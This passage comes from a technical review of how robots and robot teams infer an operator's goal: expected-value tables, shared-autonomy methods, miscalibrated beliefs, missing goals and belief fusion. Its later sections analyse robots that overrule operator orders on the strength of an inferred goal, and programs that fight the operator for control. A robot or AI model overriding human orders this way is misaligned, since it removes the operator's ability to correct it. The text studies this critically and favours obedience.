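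| Plan | Before the turn (A 0.495, B 0.010, C 0.495) | After the turn (A 0.873, B 0.003, C 0.125) |
|---|---|---|
| All three to A | 4.95 | 8.73 |
| Two to A, one to C | 6.43 | 7.61 |
| One to each area | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Ask, then send all three | 9.00 | 9.00 |

Before the turn, A and C are equally likely, so a most-likely-goal policy picks one arbitrarily and sends everyone there. That is slightly worse than ignoring the belief and sending one robot to each area. Weighing the plans by the belief leads to the two-one split. After the turn, both rules send everyone to A. If p is the belief in A and C has the rest, sending everyone to A beats the two-one split when 10p > 8p + 5(1 − p), or p is above about 0.71. Asking the operator remains the best plan until p reaches 0.9.

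Splitting up helps here because each extra robot adds less than the one before. The first adds 5 points, the second 3 and the third 2. If the job needed all three robots, as lifting a heavy beam might, a split team would score no points. We can learn little about this option from studies of single robots, because one robot cannot split up.

The most points the team should give up for an answer is the difference between 10 and the value of its best plan without one, which is 3.57 before the turn and 1.27 after it. Asking is less useful when the operator is less reliable. If there is a one in five chance that the operator is too busy to reply, asking after the turn is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8.73 − 1 = 8.75, hardly more than the 8.73 from going straight to A. Asking before the turn is still worth 8.29, compared with 6.43 for the best plan without asking.

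The robots could also wait for the operator's next steering command. Under the model of the operator used earlier, that move has about a 40 per cent chance each of pointing to A or to C, and either would raise that goal's probability to 0.873. Any other move would leave the robots about as unsure as before. Waiting for one move and then choosing the best plan without asking is worth about 8.22 points, minus any penalty for the delay. This is much better than splitting up at once and, if the delay carries no penalty, also better than asking a question with a penalty above 1.78 points.

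### Blending actions or weighing them

Research on these choices comes mainly from shared autonomy, in which a person and a program control one robot together. A common approach, predict-then-blend, finds the most likely goal and mixes the person's command a_H with the program's action for that goal, a_R:

a = (1 − α) a_H + α a_R

The share α rises with the program's confidence. One way to measure confidence is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which is zero when one goal is certain and highest when all goals are equally likely. In the search example, entropy starts at 1.58 bits, then falls to 1.07 after the two upward moves and to 0.57 after the turn. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) has the person drive directly when entropy is high and the robot act autonomously when it is low.

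Entropy measures how unsure the robot is about the goal, but not how much a wrong guess would matter. It is one bit for an even choice between two goals, whether they are doors of the same building or opposite ends of a town. Blending also assumes that a person is ready to take over when α is low, but an operator who is steering robot 1 gives robots 2 and 3 no commands to blend with.

Some systems average the actions recommended for all the possible goals. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) multiplies each goal's recommended action by the goal's probability, adds the results to get the program's action, Σ P(g) π_g(s), and then blends in the person's command. Averaging can produce an action that suits no goal. At the fork, the road to A turns left and the road to C goes straight on, so with equal probabilities the average points diagonally at the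 corner between them.

Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, average the costs of actions instead:

Q(b, a, u) = Σ b(g) Q_g(x, a, u)

Here b(g) is the belief in goal g, x is the robot's position, u is the person's command, and Q_g is the total future cost of action a if the goal is g. The robot looks for the action with the lowest weighted cost. On the shared road, driving on is good for both A and C, so the robot can help fully without knowing which one the operator wants. A system that waits for confidence in one goal would give less help there. In practice the arm moves continuously, and Javdani and colleagues' method follows only the local slope of the weighted cost. This slope adds the pulls towards each goal, so the method can behave much like averaging actions when the robot is between two goals.

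The formula is easy to compute because it assumes that the robot will know the goal immediately after its next action, which lets it treat each goal as a separate problem. Under that assumption, the robot never has a reason to gather information. At the fork, the formula would value waiting for one more command at 10 points, minus the penalty for the delay, when the true value is 8.22. Robots using it would have no reason to ask a question that carried a penalty, and if the operator was busy elsewhere, they could keep waiting for a command that never came.

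Javdani and colleagues defend the assumption for their setting because someone operating an arm gives commands constantly and would probably find questions frustrating. The assumption is much less suitable for robot 2 while the operator is steering robot 1.

They also count only the person's commands as evidence about the goal, and ignore movement caused by the robot's own assistance. Otherwise, a robot that calculated a high probability for the cup would move its arm towards the cup, count that movement as further evidence, and keep raising the probability. A team needs the same precaution. If software is helping to steer robot 1 towards A, robot 1's teammates should not treat the whole movement as the operator's choice.

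Ten people tested the method on a real robot arm, using two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a glass. They finished faster with it than with predict-then-blend (p = 0.006) and gave less input (p = 0.021). Some of this advantage may come from earlier help, because the new method assisted from the start, while the blending system gave no help until the hand was near an object. One participant left one direction of movement to the program, because it was already moving the arm that way towards all three objects.

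Even so, people tended to prefer blending. On a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (the new method), the average preference was 2.9, which was not significantly different from neutral. Participants felt less in control with the new method, and some ended up working against movements they had not expected.

### Learning a policy over beliefs

A policy can also learn from experience when to commit and when to keep its options open. Lin and colleagues, whose model of the operator supplied the probabilities in the search example, make the goal belief part of the input to reinforcement learning. The agent's belief state is

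b = [s, η, p]

where s is the positions of the person and the agent, η records which tasks are finished, and p is the probability of each goal. They prove that the next belief state depends only on the current one and the agent's action. Standard reinforcement learning can therefore treat the belief state as if it were an ordinary, fully observed state. The reward for an action is its average over the person's possible goals and moves, weighted by their probabilities.

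Unlike hindsight optimisation, this method trains the policy on whole sequences in which the belief changes gradually. The policy can learn that one more steering command will probably help identify the goal but may not be enough, which is how the value of 8.22 arises. If the agent could also ask questions, the policy could learn when asking is worthwhile. The experiment did not test this, because the agent could only move up, down, left or right.

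The test used the nine-task grid described earlier. Each finished task added 100 points and each step subtracted 2. Lin and colleagues trained a Q-learning network entirely on simulated people and compared it with three simpler rules. One planned for the most likely goal, another weighted each goal by its probability under the belief, much like hindsight optimisation, and the last chose the most probable action given the belief. They tested each policy with the person's true goal, with a goal inferred from the person's movements, and with all goals kept equally probable throughout.

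| Policy | True goal | Inferred goal | No knowledge of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned over beliefs | 776.07 | 775.21 | 773.42 |
| Most probable action | 768.98 | 768.54 | 763.38 |
| Weighted by belief | 769.21 | 764.52 | 754.79 |
| Most likely goal | 768.74 | 763.13 | 754.47 |

The learned policy scored highest throughout, but knowing the true goal raised its score by only 2.65 points over having no knowledge of it, little more than the penalty for one step. The most-likely-goal policy gained 14.27 points. Even with no knowledge of the goal, the learned policy scored higher than the other three did when they knew it. Uncertainty about the person's current goal cannot explain that difference. A more likely explanation is that the learned policy planned better for the tasks that came afterwards.

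Intent mattered so little partly because all nine tasks needed doing, so an agent that guessed wrongly could usually still do something useful. In the search mission, by contrast, a robot in the wrong area earns nothing, and knowing the goal before the turn is worth more than a third of the maximum score. So although the grid results are good evidence that planning over beliefs can work, they are weak evidence of how much a team gains from inferring intent. Weighting goals by the belief also scored only 1.39 points more than using the most likely goal, though a lone agent could not split up between goals, as a team can.

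The learned policy's advantage over the most-likely-goal policy grew as the world became less predictable, from 12 points when moves went in the intended direction 95 per cent of the time to 26 points when they did so only 55 per cent of the time. The learned policy also stayed ahead when the simulated person acted less rationally.

### Training inference and assistance together

Lin and colleagues keep the rule that updates the belief fixed and train only the policy. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, train both. In their system, BRACE, a Bayesian module estimates the goal from the person's commands. An actor-critic network receives the full belief, the robot's situation and the distance to obstacles, and chooses how much control to give a separate expert policy.

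The Bayesian module starts by learning from 1,968 recorded cursor movements with known goals. The two parts then train together on the loss

L = α L_RL + (1 − α) L_supervised

where L_supervised measures how well the module identifies the true goal, L_RL measures how well the whole system performs, and α is a training weight that gradually shifts the emphasis to performance. If a belief leads to poor assistance, training changes the belief as well as the response to it. Farhadi and colleagues found that a module trained only to predict goals could give accurate probabilities and still cause help at the wrong moments, such as backing off in a narrow passage. The drawback is that a belief adjusted to improve one robot's assistance may be less accurate as a probability. This would matter if other robots relied on the same belief or the operator used it to check the team.

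Farhadi and colleagues also claim a mathematical advantage in terms of regret, the performance lost compared with knowing the goal. Suppose the best share of control is 0.8 for goal A and 0.2 for goal C, the belief is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for C, and the loss is half the squared distance from the best share. The regret of each rule is then:

- Most likely goal, with a share of 0.8: ½ × 0.3 × 0.6² = 0.054.
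- Full belief, with a share of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62: ½ × (0.7 × 0.18² + 0.3 × 0.42²) = 0.038.

Using the full belief reduces regret by 0.016, half the square of the distance between the two shares, 0.8 and 0.62. The reduction is therefore quadratic in that distance, as they claim, and disappears if every goal needs the same level of help. But their formulas overstate it. In this example, the main-text formula gives 0.038, the regret that remains with the full belief, and the appendix formula gives 0.054, the entire regret of the most-likely-goal rule.

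The theorem also compares using the full belief with using only the most likely goal, so it does not show that training the two parts together is better than training them separately. The evidence for joint training is an experiment in which the system succeeded 81.5 per cent of the time with a frozen belief module, 90.7 per cent with joint training from scratch, and 94.9 per cent with joint training after a long warm start. These differences are large, but the appendix also calls the frozen version the most-likely-goal baseline, so it is not clear that only the training differed.

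Twelve people used BRACE to steer a cursor past obstacles to a target. They succeeded in 98.3 per cent of trials and took 3.3 seconds on average. The best of the other automatic methods had a success rate of 92.5 per cent and an average time of 5.1 seconds. Without help, the figures were 72.1 per cent and 8.4 seconds. In a simulated task with a simulated person, an arm had to put a cube into one of three similar bins. BRACE succeeded 86 per cent of the time, and the next best method succeeded 74 per cent of the time.

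BRACE's share of control in the cursor study started at about 0.28 and rose to 0.74 as the goal became clearer. Farhadi and colleagues conclude that assistance should be low when the goal is uncertain. However, their reward penalises help given far from the targets, which partly caused the low early assistance. Their proof also assumes that more help benefits the true goal more than the average goal. This assumption fails on the shared road, where the same help serves A and C equally well, so there is no reason to hold it back.

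### When the list of goals changes

All these methods need a fixed list of goals. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lets the list change during the task. It uses a particle filter, which represents uncertainty as a set of weighted guesses and regularly replaces them. Each guess is a possible goal, such as "open the oven". Once the oven is open, new guesses might include putting food in it.

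A language model proposes goals from a description of the scene and a history of the goals completed and rejected so far. Several copies of the model make proposals in parallel, and the system groups those that mean the same thing. It stops when its estimated coverage reaches 95 per cent, where

coverage = 1 − (number of goals proposed only once) / (total number of proposals)

If two goals each appear only once in 40 proposals, coverage is 1 − 2/40 = 0.95, and the system drops those two goals. The starting weight of each remaining goal is its share of the proposals. The system then updates the weights according to how closely the operator's joystick movements match the robot's planned movement towards each goal. Dropping rare proposals keeps the list short, but it could remove the operator's actual goal if that goal is unusual.

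The system still acts only on the most likely goal. It gives no help until one goal's weight exceeds 0.8, and then its share of control is 0.1, so the person can easily override it. If the person's movements match none of the goals, the robot returns full control to the person, and the language model takes this into account in its next proposals.

A fixed threshold of 0.8 is reasonable for such gentle help, but a team that commits all its robots needs a threshold that reflects the stakes. With the search mission's scores, the team should stop asking and commit when its belief in one goal exceeds 1 − c/10, where c is the number of points deducted for each question. A threshold of 0.8 would be right only if that deduction were 2 points.

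Twelve people used the system with a real arm on household tasks, and 11 preferred it to the alternatives. They spent less time at the joystick than with direct control, although success rates and total times were similar. On unfamiliar tasks, the system reached 100 per cent success by the third attempt, compared with about 67 per cent for a method that was told the goal in words. The comparison gave the particle filter an advantage, because only its users repeated these tasks. On the first attempt, they had to steer the robot through the whole task themselves. In a search mission, the same approach could add a boathouse to the list when a camera shows one, but each robot would then need both the updated list and the updated probabilities.

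### Acting so that the operator reveals the goal

Asking a question interrupts the operator, but robots can also make the operator's ordinary commands more informative. *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* (Gopinath and Argall, 2020) does this for people with severe motor impairments, whose controls may move a robot arm in only one or two directions at a time. To reach an object, they have to switch repeatedly between control modes, such as left–right and up–down. If two cups stand side by side at the same height, moving the arm left or right soon shows which one the person wants, while moving it up or down does not.

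When the person requests help, the program simulates a movement in each direction and predicts how its belief about the goal would change. It gives a high score to movements that would make one goal stand out and separate the others. It then switches to the mode with the highest total score, but the person still chooses the movement.

In a pilot study with a real robot arm, eight people used either a joystick or switches in a headrest. With the headrest, the method significantly reduced the number of button presses. With the joystick, it reduced manual mode switches, but the button presses needed to request help offset this reduction. Task times did not differ significantly. People succeeded in 148 of 160 trials with the method and in 94 of 96 without it, a difference that could be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.09). Some people left the suggested mode without moving the robot,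 so the program learned nothing from it.

A team could do the equivalent by choosing which robot the operator steers next. If robot 1 is still on the shared road and robot 2 has reached the fork, the operator's next command to robot 2 would show whether the goal is A or C, while a command to robot 1 probably would not. The system could offer the operator control of robot 2 first, as long as robot 1 can safely wait.

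Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, have the robot steer the shared task towards critical decision points, where people with different goals would do different things. They score a state by adding up the differences between the action probabilities for every pair of goals:

M(s) = Σ D(π_i, π_j)

D can be the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. On the shared road, A and C predict the same moves, so their distance is 0. At the fork, A predicts "left" with probability 0.7 and "up" with 0.1, while C predicts the reverse, so their distance is ½ × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6. If B gives the highest probability to a different move in both places, it is 0.6 away from each of the others. The three pairwise distances then add up to 1.2 on the shared road and 1.8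 at the fork.

The 1.2 on the shared road comes entirely from B, which the robots have almost ruled out. A score that ignores what has already happened can therefore overrate a state. In their cooking experiment, Ghose and colleagues include the history when they estimate how much the person's future actions would change the belief. The robot looks up to four moves ahead and balances this information against how useful its own actions would be across the possible recipes.

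The robot tends to do work that many recipes share, such as fetching a spoon, and leaves the steps that reveal more about the intended meal to the person. In simulation, the robot and a simulated person took turns preparing one of 30 meals, which needed 18.7 steps on average. The table shows how many unnecessary steps each method added.

| Method | Extra steps |
|---|---|
| Decision points, using the history | 0.70 |
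| Seeking the most information | 7.02 |
| Decision points, ignoring the history | 9.46 |
| Bayesian Delegation, which does not try to influence the person | 11.0 |

The simulated person never changed goal and always followed a valid sequence for the recipe. The goal predictor had learned from sequences of the same kind. A real person might make mistakes, or fetch the spoon before the robot could. The real robot was tested only in two case studies, with one of the researchers as the partner. The method added one step in one study and three in the other, compared with seven to ten for the alternatives.

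A search team could apply the same idea by having robots 2 and 3 drive up the shared road and stop at the fork. This would be useful for both A and C, and the operator's next command would be more likely to reveal the goal. But if the operator was busy with something else, the robots would in effect be interrupting to ask where to go, and the team should account for both the interruption and the delay.

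### From one robot to a team

The studies in this section each tested a single robot or software agent, and Lin and colleagues leave multi-agent settings to future work. Parts of the calculation carry over easily to teams. If the robots are interchangeable, a central planner only needs to compare how many go to each area. Ten robots can be divided among three areas in 66 ways, few enough for the planner to check them all.

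Without a central planner, the robots also have to agree on who does what. If each robot chose between A and C by tossing a coin before the turn, the team's expected score would be about 6.06, not much worse than the 6.43 for an agreed split. If all three broke the tie in the same way, the expected score would be 4.95. The robots also need to coordinate their questions. One question can serve the whole team, but each question deducts 1 point, so if all three robots asked separately, the value of asking would fall from 9 to 7. After the turn, that would be worse than going straight to A.

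Differences between the robots' beliefs can also make a good plan fail, as in the earlier case where robot 3 misses the turn. If the team has agreed that robot 3 will go to C unless A becomes likely enough for everyone to go there, robot 3 goes to C while the others go to A. The expected score is then 7.61 instead of 8.73. Sharing the observation before the robots separate raises the expected score by 1.12 points, so it is worth doing if sending the message lowers the score by less than that.

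In principle, a Dec-POMDP can include all of this by adding the operator's goal to the hidden state. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard approach. An imaginary coordinator knows only what all the team members know. It keeps a belief about everything else and gives each member a rule for turning its private information into an action. This can define the best joint policy, but computing that policy is usually impractical because the coordinator has to choose among whole rules, including rules about what to say, for every possible belief.

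Mangalindan and colleagues therefore approximate the calculation with language models. In their task, a person and a robot arm build one structure from coloured blocks, and each sees only their own two-dimensional view of the target. One part of the system predicts what the person would do under each possible goal and compares each prediction with what they did. Other parts plan the next step and handle conversation, while conventional code rejects physically impossible moves.

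Five people tried the system in a pilot study. They all finished, in an average of 5.2 steps with goal inference and 6.4 without it, but the sample is very small and the belief was updated only twice per task. The failure of the comparison policy may be the more useful result for teams. Two agents had learned that policy by training together with a central critic, and in simulation they finished all ten tasks in an average of five steps. When one of them worked with a language-model planner instead, the pair never finished within 15 steps. Four of the five people in the pilot also gave up on the comparison policy in frustration. A team that learns to act on its beliefs alongside a simulated operator could fail in the same way when a real operator behaves differently.

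## When the team trusts an inferred goal too much

The rules in the previous section assume that the goal belief is well calibrated. When the robots give area A a probability of 0.9, the operator should want A about nine times in ten. A team over-trusts an inferred goal when it acts on that goal with more confidence than the evidence warrants. This can happen even when the team applies Bayes' rule correctly, because the calculation relies on a model of the operator, a list of goals and an assumption that the signals are independent, any of which may be wrong.

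### Misjudging the operator's reliability

In the search example, the rationality parameter q was 0.6, and the operator's three moves (up, up, left) gave A a probability of 0.873. If the designers had set q to 0.9 for the same operator, the robots would have treated the left turn as 37 times as likely under A as under C, instead of seven times, and their belief in A would have reached 0.974. They would have valued going straight to A at 9.74 points, when it was really worth 8.73, and so skipped a question worth 9. They would have expected to pick the wrong area about once in 38 missions, but would actually have done so about once in eight.

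The opposite mistake also loses points. The table adds a fourth move, another left, which again suits only A. Each loss is the average number of points lost relative to the best choice for an operator whose q really is 0.6.

| Assumed q | Belief in A after three moves | Choice and loss | Belief in A after four moves | Choice and loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.62 | Ask, 0 | 0.76 | Ask, 0.80 |
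| 0.6 | 0.87 | Ask, 0 | 0.98 | Go to A, 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | Go to A, 0.27 | 0.999 | Go to A, 0 |

Setting q low for safety therefore has a downside. In this example, a low q loses more points than a high one, though it loses them through needless questions rather than failed missions.

With equal priors, A comes first at every value of q in the table. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves a more general result. If a robot uses no prior and acts on the reward that best explains the operator's orders, a wrong rationality parameter does not change its actions, because the error only scales the estimated reward up or down. If the robot uses a prior, the error can change them. In the earlier case where the briefing gave C a prior of 0.6, the three moves put A first with probability 0.70 if q is 0.6, but leave C first with probability 0.57 if q is 0.2.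 The result also does not cover the decision whether to ask, which depends on the size of the belief as well as the ranking.

One remedy is to estimate the operator's reliability along with the goal. But if the robots start by giving q = 0.6 and q = 0.9 equal chances, the three moves still leave the belief in A at 0.94, high enough to skip the question. All three moves suit A, so they favour the higher q by about two to one, and three moves are too few to correct that estimate. Past missions in which the operator confirmed the goal afterwards would be a better guide to reliability. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) describes a richer version, which learns several models of people who reason to different depths about their partner and estimates during the task which model fits.

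### A goal that nobody listed

The probabilities in a goal belief always add up to one, even if the operator wants something that isn't on the list. Suppose the operator is steering robot 1 towards a boathouse that nobody has marked. Of ten moves, four are best for A, two for C and one for B. With q at 0.6, the belief in A reaches 0.98. But an operator choosing moves at random would be about four times as likely to produce this sequence as one who wanted A. The belief doesn't reflect this because Bayes' rule only compares the listed goals with one another.

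The simplest remedy is to add "none of these" to the list and model it as random steering. If this option starts with a probability of 0.1, it rises to 0.56 after the ten moves, and the belief in A drops to 0.43. The boathouse still isn't on the list, but the robots now have good reason to ask the operator about the goal.

Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, tested what happens when an assistance program doesn't know about the user's goal, using 18 people and one real robot arm. People had to grasp an object behind two others, and the program knew only about the two in front. They did significantly better without assistance. They rated their frustration at 5.3 out of 7 with the program and 1.6 without it, and nobody preferred the program. The researchers designed the task to be easy without assistance and hard for the program,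 so the study illustrates how much harm a missing goal can do but doesn't measure how often that harm occurs.

Their own method builds the list from a camera on the robot's wrist, and it let people finish this task faster and with less steering (both p < 0.001). In another task, where the first program had a complete list, the camera method's time was within about 10 per cent of that program's. But a camera can only add goals in view, so it would not help an operator who wanted the team to go back and check a street again.

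### Checking whether any goal fits

Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, turn the rationality parameter into a test of the list itself. Instead of fixing it in advance, their method, CASA, estimates a value for each goal:

β̂ = tk / (2(λ + excess cost))

Here t is the number of time steps so far, k is the number of movement commands per step, and λ is a constant that keeps the estimate from growing too large. The excess cost is how much worse the person's route is than the best route to that goal, assuming the rest of the route is perfect. A high β̂ means the goal explains the steering well. If β̂ is low for every goal, the person's actual goal is probably missing from the list.

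The person's share of control is 1/β̂ for the most likely goal, capped at 1. For 20 steps on an arm with seven joints, tk is 140. If λ and the excess cost add up to 10, β̂ is 7 and the person keeps 14 per cent of the control. If they add up to 140, β̂ is 0.5 and the person has full control. A similar check would work in the boathouse example, where the value of q that best fits the ten moves is 0.2 for A and zero for B and C, far below the 0.6 that the robots use for this operator.

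Zurek and colleagues first steered a simulated arm along a perfect route to an unlisted goal. The ordinary belief in one of the listed goals quickly rose to 1, so a program that shared control according to that belief would have left the person with no control. CASA's confidence stayed low enough to leave the person in full control.

Eleven people then used a keyboard to steer the simulated arm. When the goal was on the list, CASA did about as well as a standard blending method, which gave more help as the arm approached the predicted goal. In two tasks whose goals were missing from the list, people pressed fewer keys (p = 0.0005) and stayed closer to the intended path (p = 0.005) with CASA than with blending. They did about as well as with no assistance, which is the best this check can achieve alone. After five demonstrations of each new task, the robot learned to help with it, which reduced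 people's effort. Blending produced smoother movement in the pouring task, but only because it moved the arm to the wrong place and stopped people from pouring.

The test cannot reliably distinguish a missing goal from poor steering. Someone who wanted A but steered badly could also produce a q of 0.2, and Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that a very noisy operator may appear to be doing something new. Handing back control is safe when one person operates one robot arm. In a search team, the operator can take control of only one robot, so the other two would have to stop or ask.

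Fu and colleagues, whose language model keeps proposing new goals, use two simpler safeguards. They cap every goal's probability at 0.95, and their robot gives no help when the person's movement points more than 90 degrees away from the movement for every goal. The cap makes it easier to recover from a mistake, but it would not stop the search team from committing to a goal, since 0.95 is above the 0.9 at which asking stops being worthwhile. The angle test rarely withholds help if the listed goals lie in several directions around the robot, because almost any movement is then within 90 degrees of the movement for one of them.

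### When the wrong goal fits well

CASA builds on an earlier check by Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, which concerns how a person wants a task done. The robot considers combinations of preference weights θ and rationality β, and updates the belief in each combination:

b′(θ, β) ∝ P(input | θ, β) b(θ, β)

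If the best-fitting β is below a threshold for every θ, the robot concludes that the person cares about something it cannot represent.

Twelve people guided a real robot arm by hand as it carried a coffee cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's model included efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When the researchers told people to keep the cup away from the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations led to high confidence in the correct preference. When they told people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the model didn't account for, confidence was correctly low for every preference.

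The check failed when people started from a different position. Some routes that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop, and these made the robot confident that the laptop was what mattered. Other people's routes ignored the laptop, so combining all twelve demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence again. A varied set of demonstrations can therefore show that a pattern in one of them was a coincidence.

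The same coincidence would make every check so far fail if the boathouse lay beyond A on the same road. Up, up and left would be the best moves for reaching A, and the robots would see no sign of a mistake until the operator drove past A. By then, robots 2 and 3 might already be searching the wrong area. A richer model leaves out fewer goals, but Bobu and colleagues point out that it also makes such false explanations more likely.

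When a robot detects a correction it cannot explain, Bobu and colleagues suggest that it could stop and ask or, in some assistive tasks, ignore the correction and carry on. Ignoring it prevents the robot from learning a false preference. In one of their examples, a person pushed the robot's arm to keep a cup upright, but the robot's model did not include the cup's orientation. With a fixed β, the robot wrongly learned a preference about distance from the table and began to swing back and forth. When it estimated β instead, it mostly avoided this. In a search mission, though, the correction that the robots cannot explain may be the most important one, so it would be safer for them to obey it without learning from it.

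### Counting the same evidence repeatedly

Communication can make a team overconfident even when its model of the operator is right. In the earlier example of double counting, two robots that saw the same left turn raised the belief in A to 0.98, and three would raise it to 0.997. Exchanging labelled signals prevents this, but robots with limited bandwidth often exchange only their conclusions, which makes it hard to tell how much those conclusions overlap. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) attributes the overlap to shared starting assumptions, overlapping observations, common models of movement and relayed messages.

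A standard remedy is covariance intersection, which gives a safe combined estimate when the overlap is unknown. For two estimates m₁ and m₂ of one quantity, with variances P₁ and P₂, the combined variance P and estimate m are

1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

m = P [ω m₁/P₁ + (1 − ω) m₂/P₂]

where the weight ω is between 0 and 1. If both variances are 4, treating the estimates as independent would halve the variance to 2, while covariance intersection leaves it at 4. The equivalent for goal beliefs is to raise each belief to a power before multiplying, with the powers adding up to 1:

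P(g) ∝ P₁(g)^ω × P₂(g)^(1−ω)

The table applies this rule with equal weights to two robots that started with A and C equally likely and B ruled out. Each signal favours A by 7 to 1.

| What the robots saw | Correct belief in A | Multiplying | Covariance intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both saw the same turn | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Each saw a different, independent signal | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
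| One saw the turn, the other saw nothing | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

The rule never makes the robots overconfident, but it discards real evidence. In the last row, the robot that saw the turn becomes less certain just because its teammate was looking elsewhere. *Decentralized Poisson Multi-Bernoulli Filtering for Vehicle Tracking* (2019) describes such fusion as never overconfident and therefore not optimal. *Multi-robot Learning-based Informative Path Planning Using Spatio-Temporal Gaussian Process Kalman Filter* (2026) reports the same drawback for robots that build a shared map, where a single weight also discounts information about places only one robot has seen.

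Two refinements keep more of the evidence. The first, in *Nonlinear Heterogeneous Bayesian Decentralized Data Fusion* (2022), discounts only the quantities that both robots estimate. This wouldn't help with a goal belief, since every robot estimates the same goal. The second is a channel filter, a record of the information two neighbours already have in common, which they can subtract before combining their estimates. *Conservative Filtering for Heterogeneous Decentralized Data Fusion in Dynamic Robotic Systems* (2022) explains that if a robot discounts its own estimate but not this record, the record can end up with more information than the robot has. The robot's next message would then wrongly reduce its neighbour's certainty, so the method discounts the record too.

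These methods come from research on tracking and mapping, where a later measurement can often reveal a mistake. An inferred goal is harder to check, because the robots may get no further signal until the operator objects.

### One mistake, three robots

Correct sharing gives all the robots the same belief, so they also make the same mistakes. If they believe with probability 0.873 that the goal is A and all go there together, the team scores nothing in about 13 per cent of missions.

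Suppose instead that each robot had separate evidence, was right with probability 0.873, and followed its own estimate. The team would average 9.19 points, and all three robots would be wrong only 0.2 per cent of the time. If they pooled their estimates and followed the majority, the average would rise to 9.56, but the chance of a complete failure would rise to 4.4 per cent, because all three robots would go to the wrong place whenever the majority was wrong.

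Three robots watching one operator, however, see the same few moves and usually run the same software, so they share the same wrong q and all leave out the boathouse. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

Splitting the team limits the damage. Sending two robots to A and one to C has a lower average score after the turn, but it scores nothing only if the operator wants neither area. The team can also send robot 1 towards A while the others wait at the fork, which gives the operator a chance to object before the whole team is in the wrong place.

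Research has not yet established how often real robot teams trust an inferred goal too much. Prem Maben and colleagues note that researchers have not yet extensively studied the potential of the framework behind their search-and-rescue platform to infer operator intent. Belsare's and Fu's recent tests each used a single robot arm.

### Whether to follow the order or the inference

An order from the operator may contradict what the robots have inferred. Milli and colleagues study this conflict in a model with one person and one robot. The reward for an action is a weighted sum of its features, such as speed and battery use. The person knows the weights, and the robot doesn't. At each step, the person orders an action and the robot decides whether to carry it out. The robot's autonomy advantage is the average extra reward from its own choice:

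Δ = E[R(robot's choice) − R(ordered action)]

A robot that always obeys has a Δ of zero, so it never does better than the person's decisions. A robot with a correct model, which weighs the possible rewards by their probabilities, does at least as well on average, because carrying out the order is always one of its options. It does strictly better if the person sometimes makes mistakes. Over many orders the mistakes average out, and the robot learns the weights and eventually follows only the orders that are best. When the person is less reliable, the robot's eventual advantage is greater, but it takes longer to learn.

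In the search example, the belief in A is 0.98 after the moves up, up, left and left. The operator then orders robot 1 back towards C. Under the model, the belief in A falls only to 0.87, so a robot that trusts its inference treats the order as a slip and keeps driving towards A. If the model is right, the robot would be correct about seven times in eight. But the model does not allow for a change of goal. If the operator has changed the goal because a witness just reported seeing the missing person in C, the robot has ignored the most important order of the mission.

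In simulations with ten features, Milli and colleagues found that leaving some out of the robot's model could make Δ negative. The robot then disobeyed too often and would have done better to follow orders. Adding irrelevant features made it more obedient, but it still eventually reached the full advantage. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend a model with too many features over one with too few.

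They also propose a check that the robot can run before it starts to disobey. A single order should nearly always make sense under some set of weights. Suppose the robot knows about speed and battery use, and can choose among three routes that are bad, middling and good on both. No set of weights makes the middling route the single best choice. If the operator orders it anyway, perhaps because the good route passes an unstable building, the robot's model may be missing something.

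The robot obeys its first B orders. For each one, it estimates the weights from that order alone and tests whether those weights would lead it to choose the action it was ordered to take. If nearly all the actions match, it switches to acting on its inference. Otherwise, it keeps obeying. With B set to ten, this robot did better than one that skipped this test when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

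No people took part. The check catches a missing feature only if the orders look inexplicable without that feature, so it could miss the coincidence with the laptop. It also assumes that the person's preferences stay the same after the trial period. A search mission may end before the operator has given ten orders.

The main argument for inference is that operators make mistakes, especially when supervising several robots. In a search-and-rescue study, Robinson and colleagues (*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, 2026) found that interventions helped when people redirected robots to cover more ground or handle difficult terrain, but were unneeded or harmful at other times. Milli and colleagues give the example of a child who accidentally switches a car to manual driving, which the car should not allow.

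The argument for obedience is that a robot's model of human preferences is almost certainly incomplete, and orders are the operator's main way to correct it. If a faulty model leads a robot to overrule an order, the robot also ignores the correction that would expose the fault. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers should err on the side of obedience for now.

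Their conclusion is persuasive for explicit orders, particularly since a robot that doubts an order can often ask for confirmation. But when the operator gives an order only to robot 1, robots 2 and 3 have to infer what it means for them. A team can sensibly follow direct orders and use inference for the robots and details that the orders leave out.

### Fighting over the controls

Disagreement can also happen continuously, through the joystick. Panagopoulos and colleagues describe conflict for control, in which a program infers the wrong goal and tries to take over, the operator overrides it, and the two keep cancelling each other's commands. This happened to the user in Belsare and colleagues' study who thought the robot was stuck in "an infinite loop".

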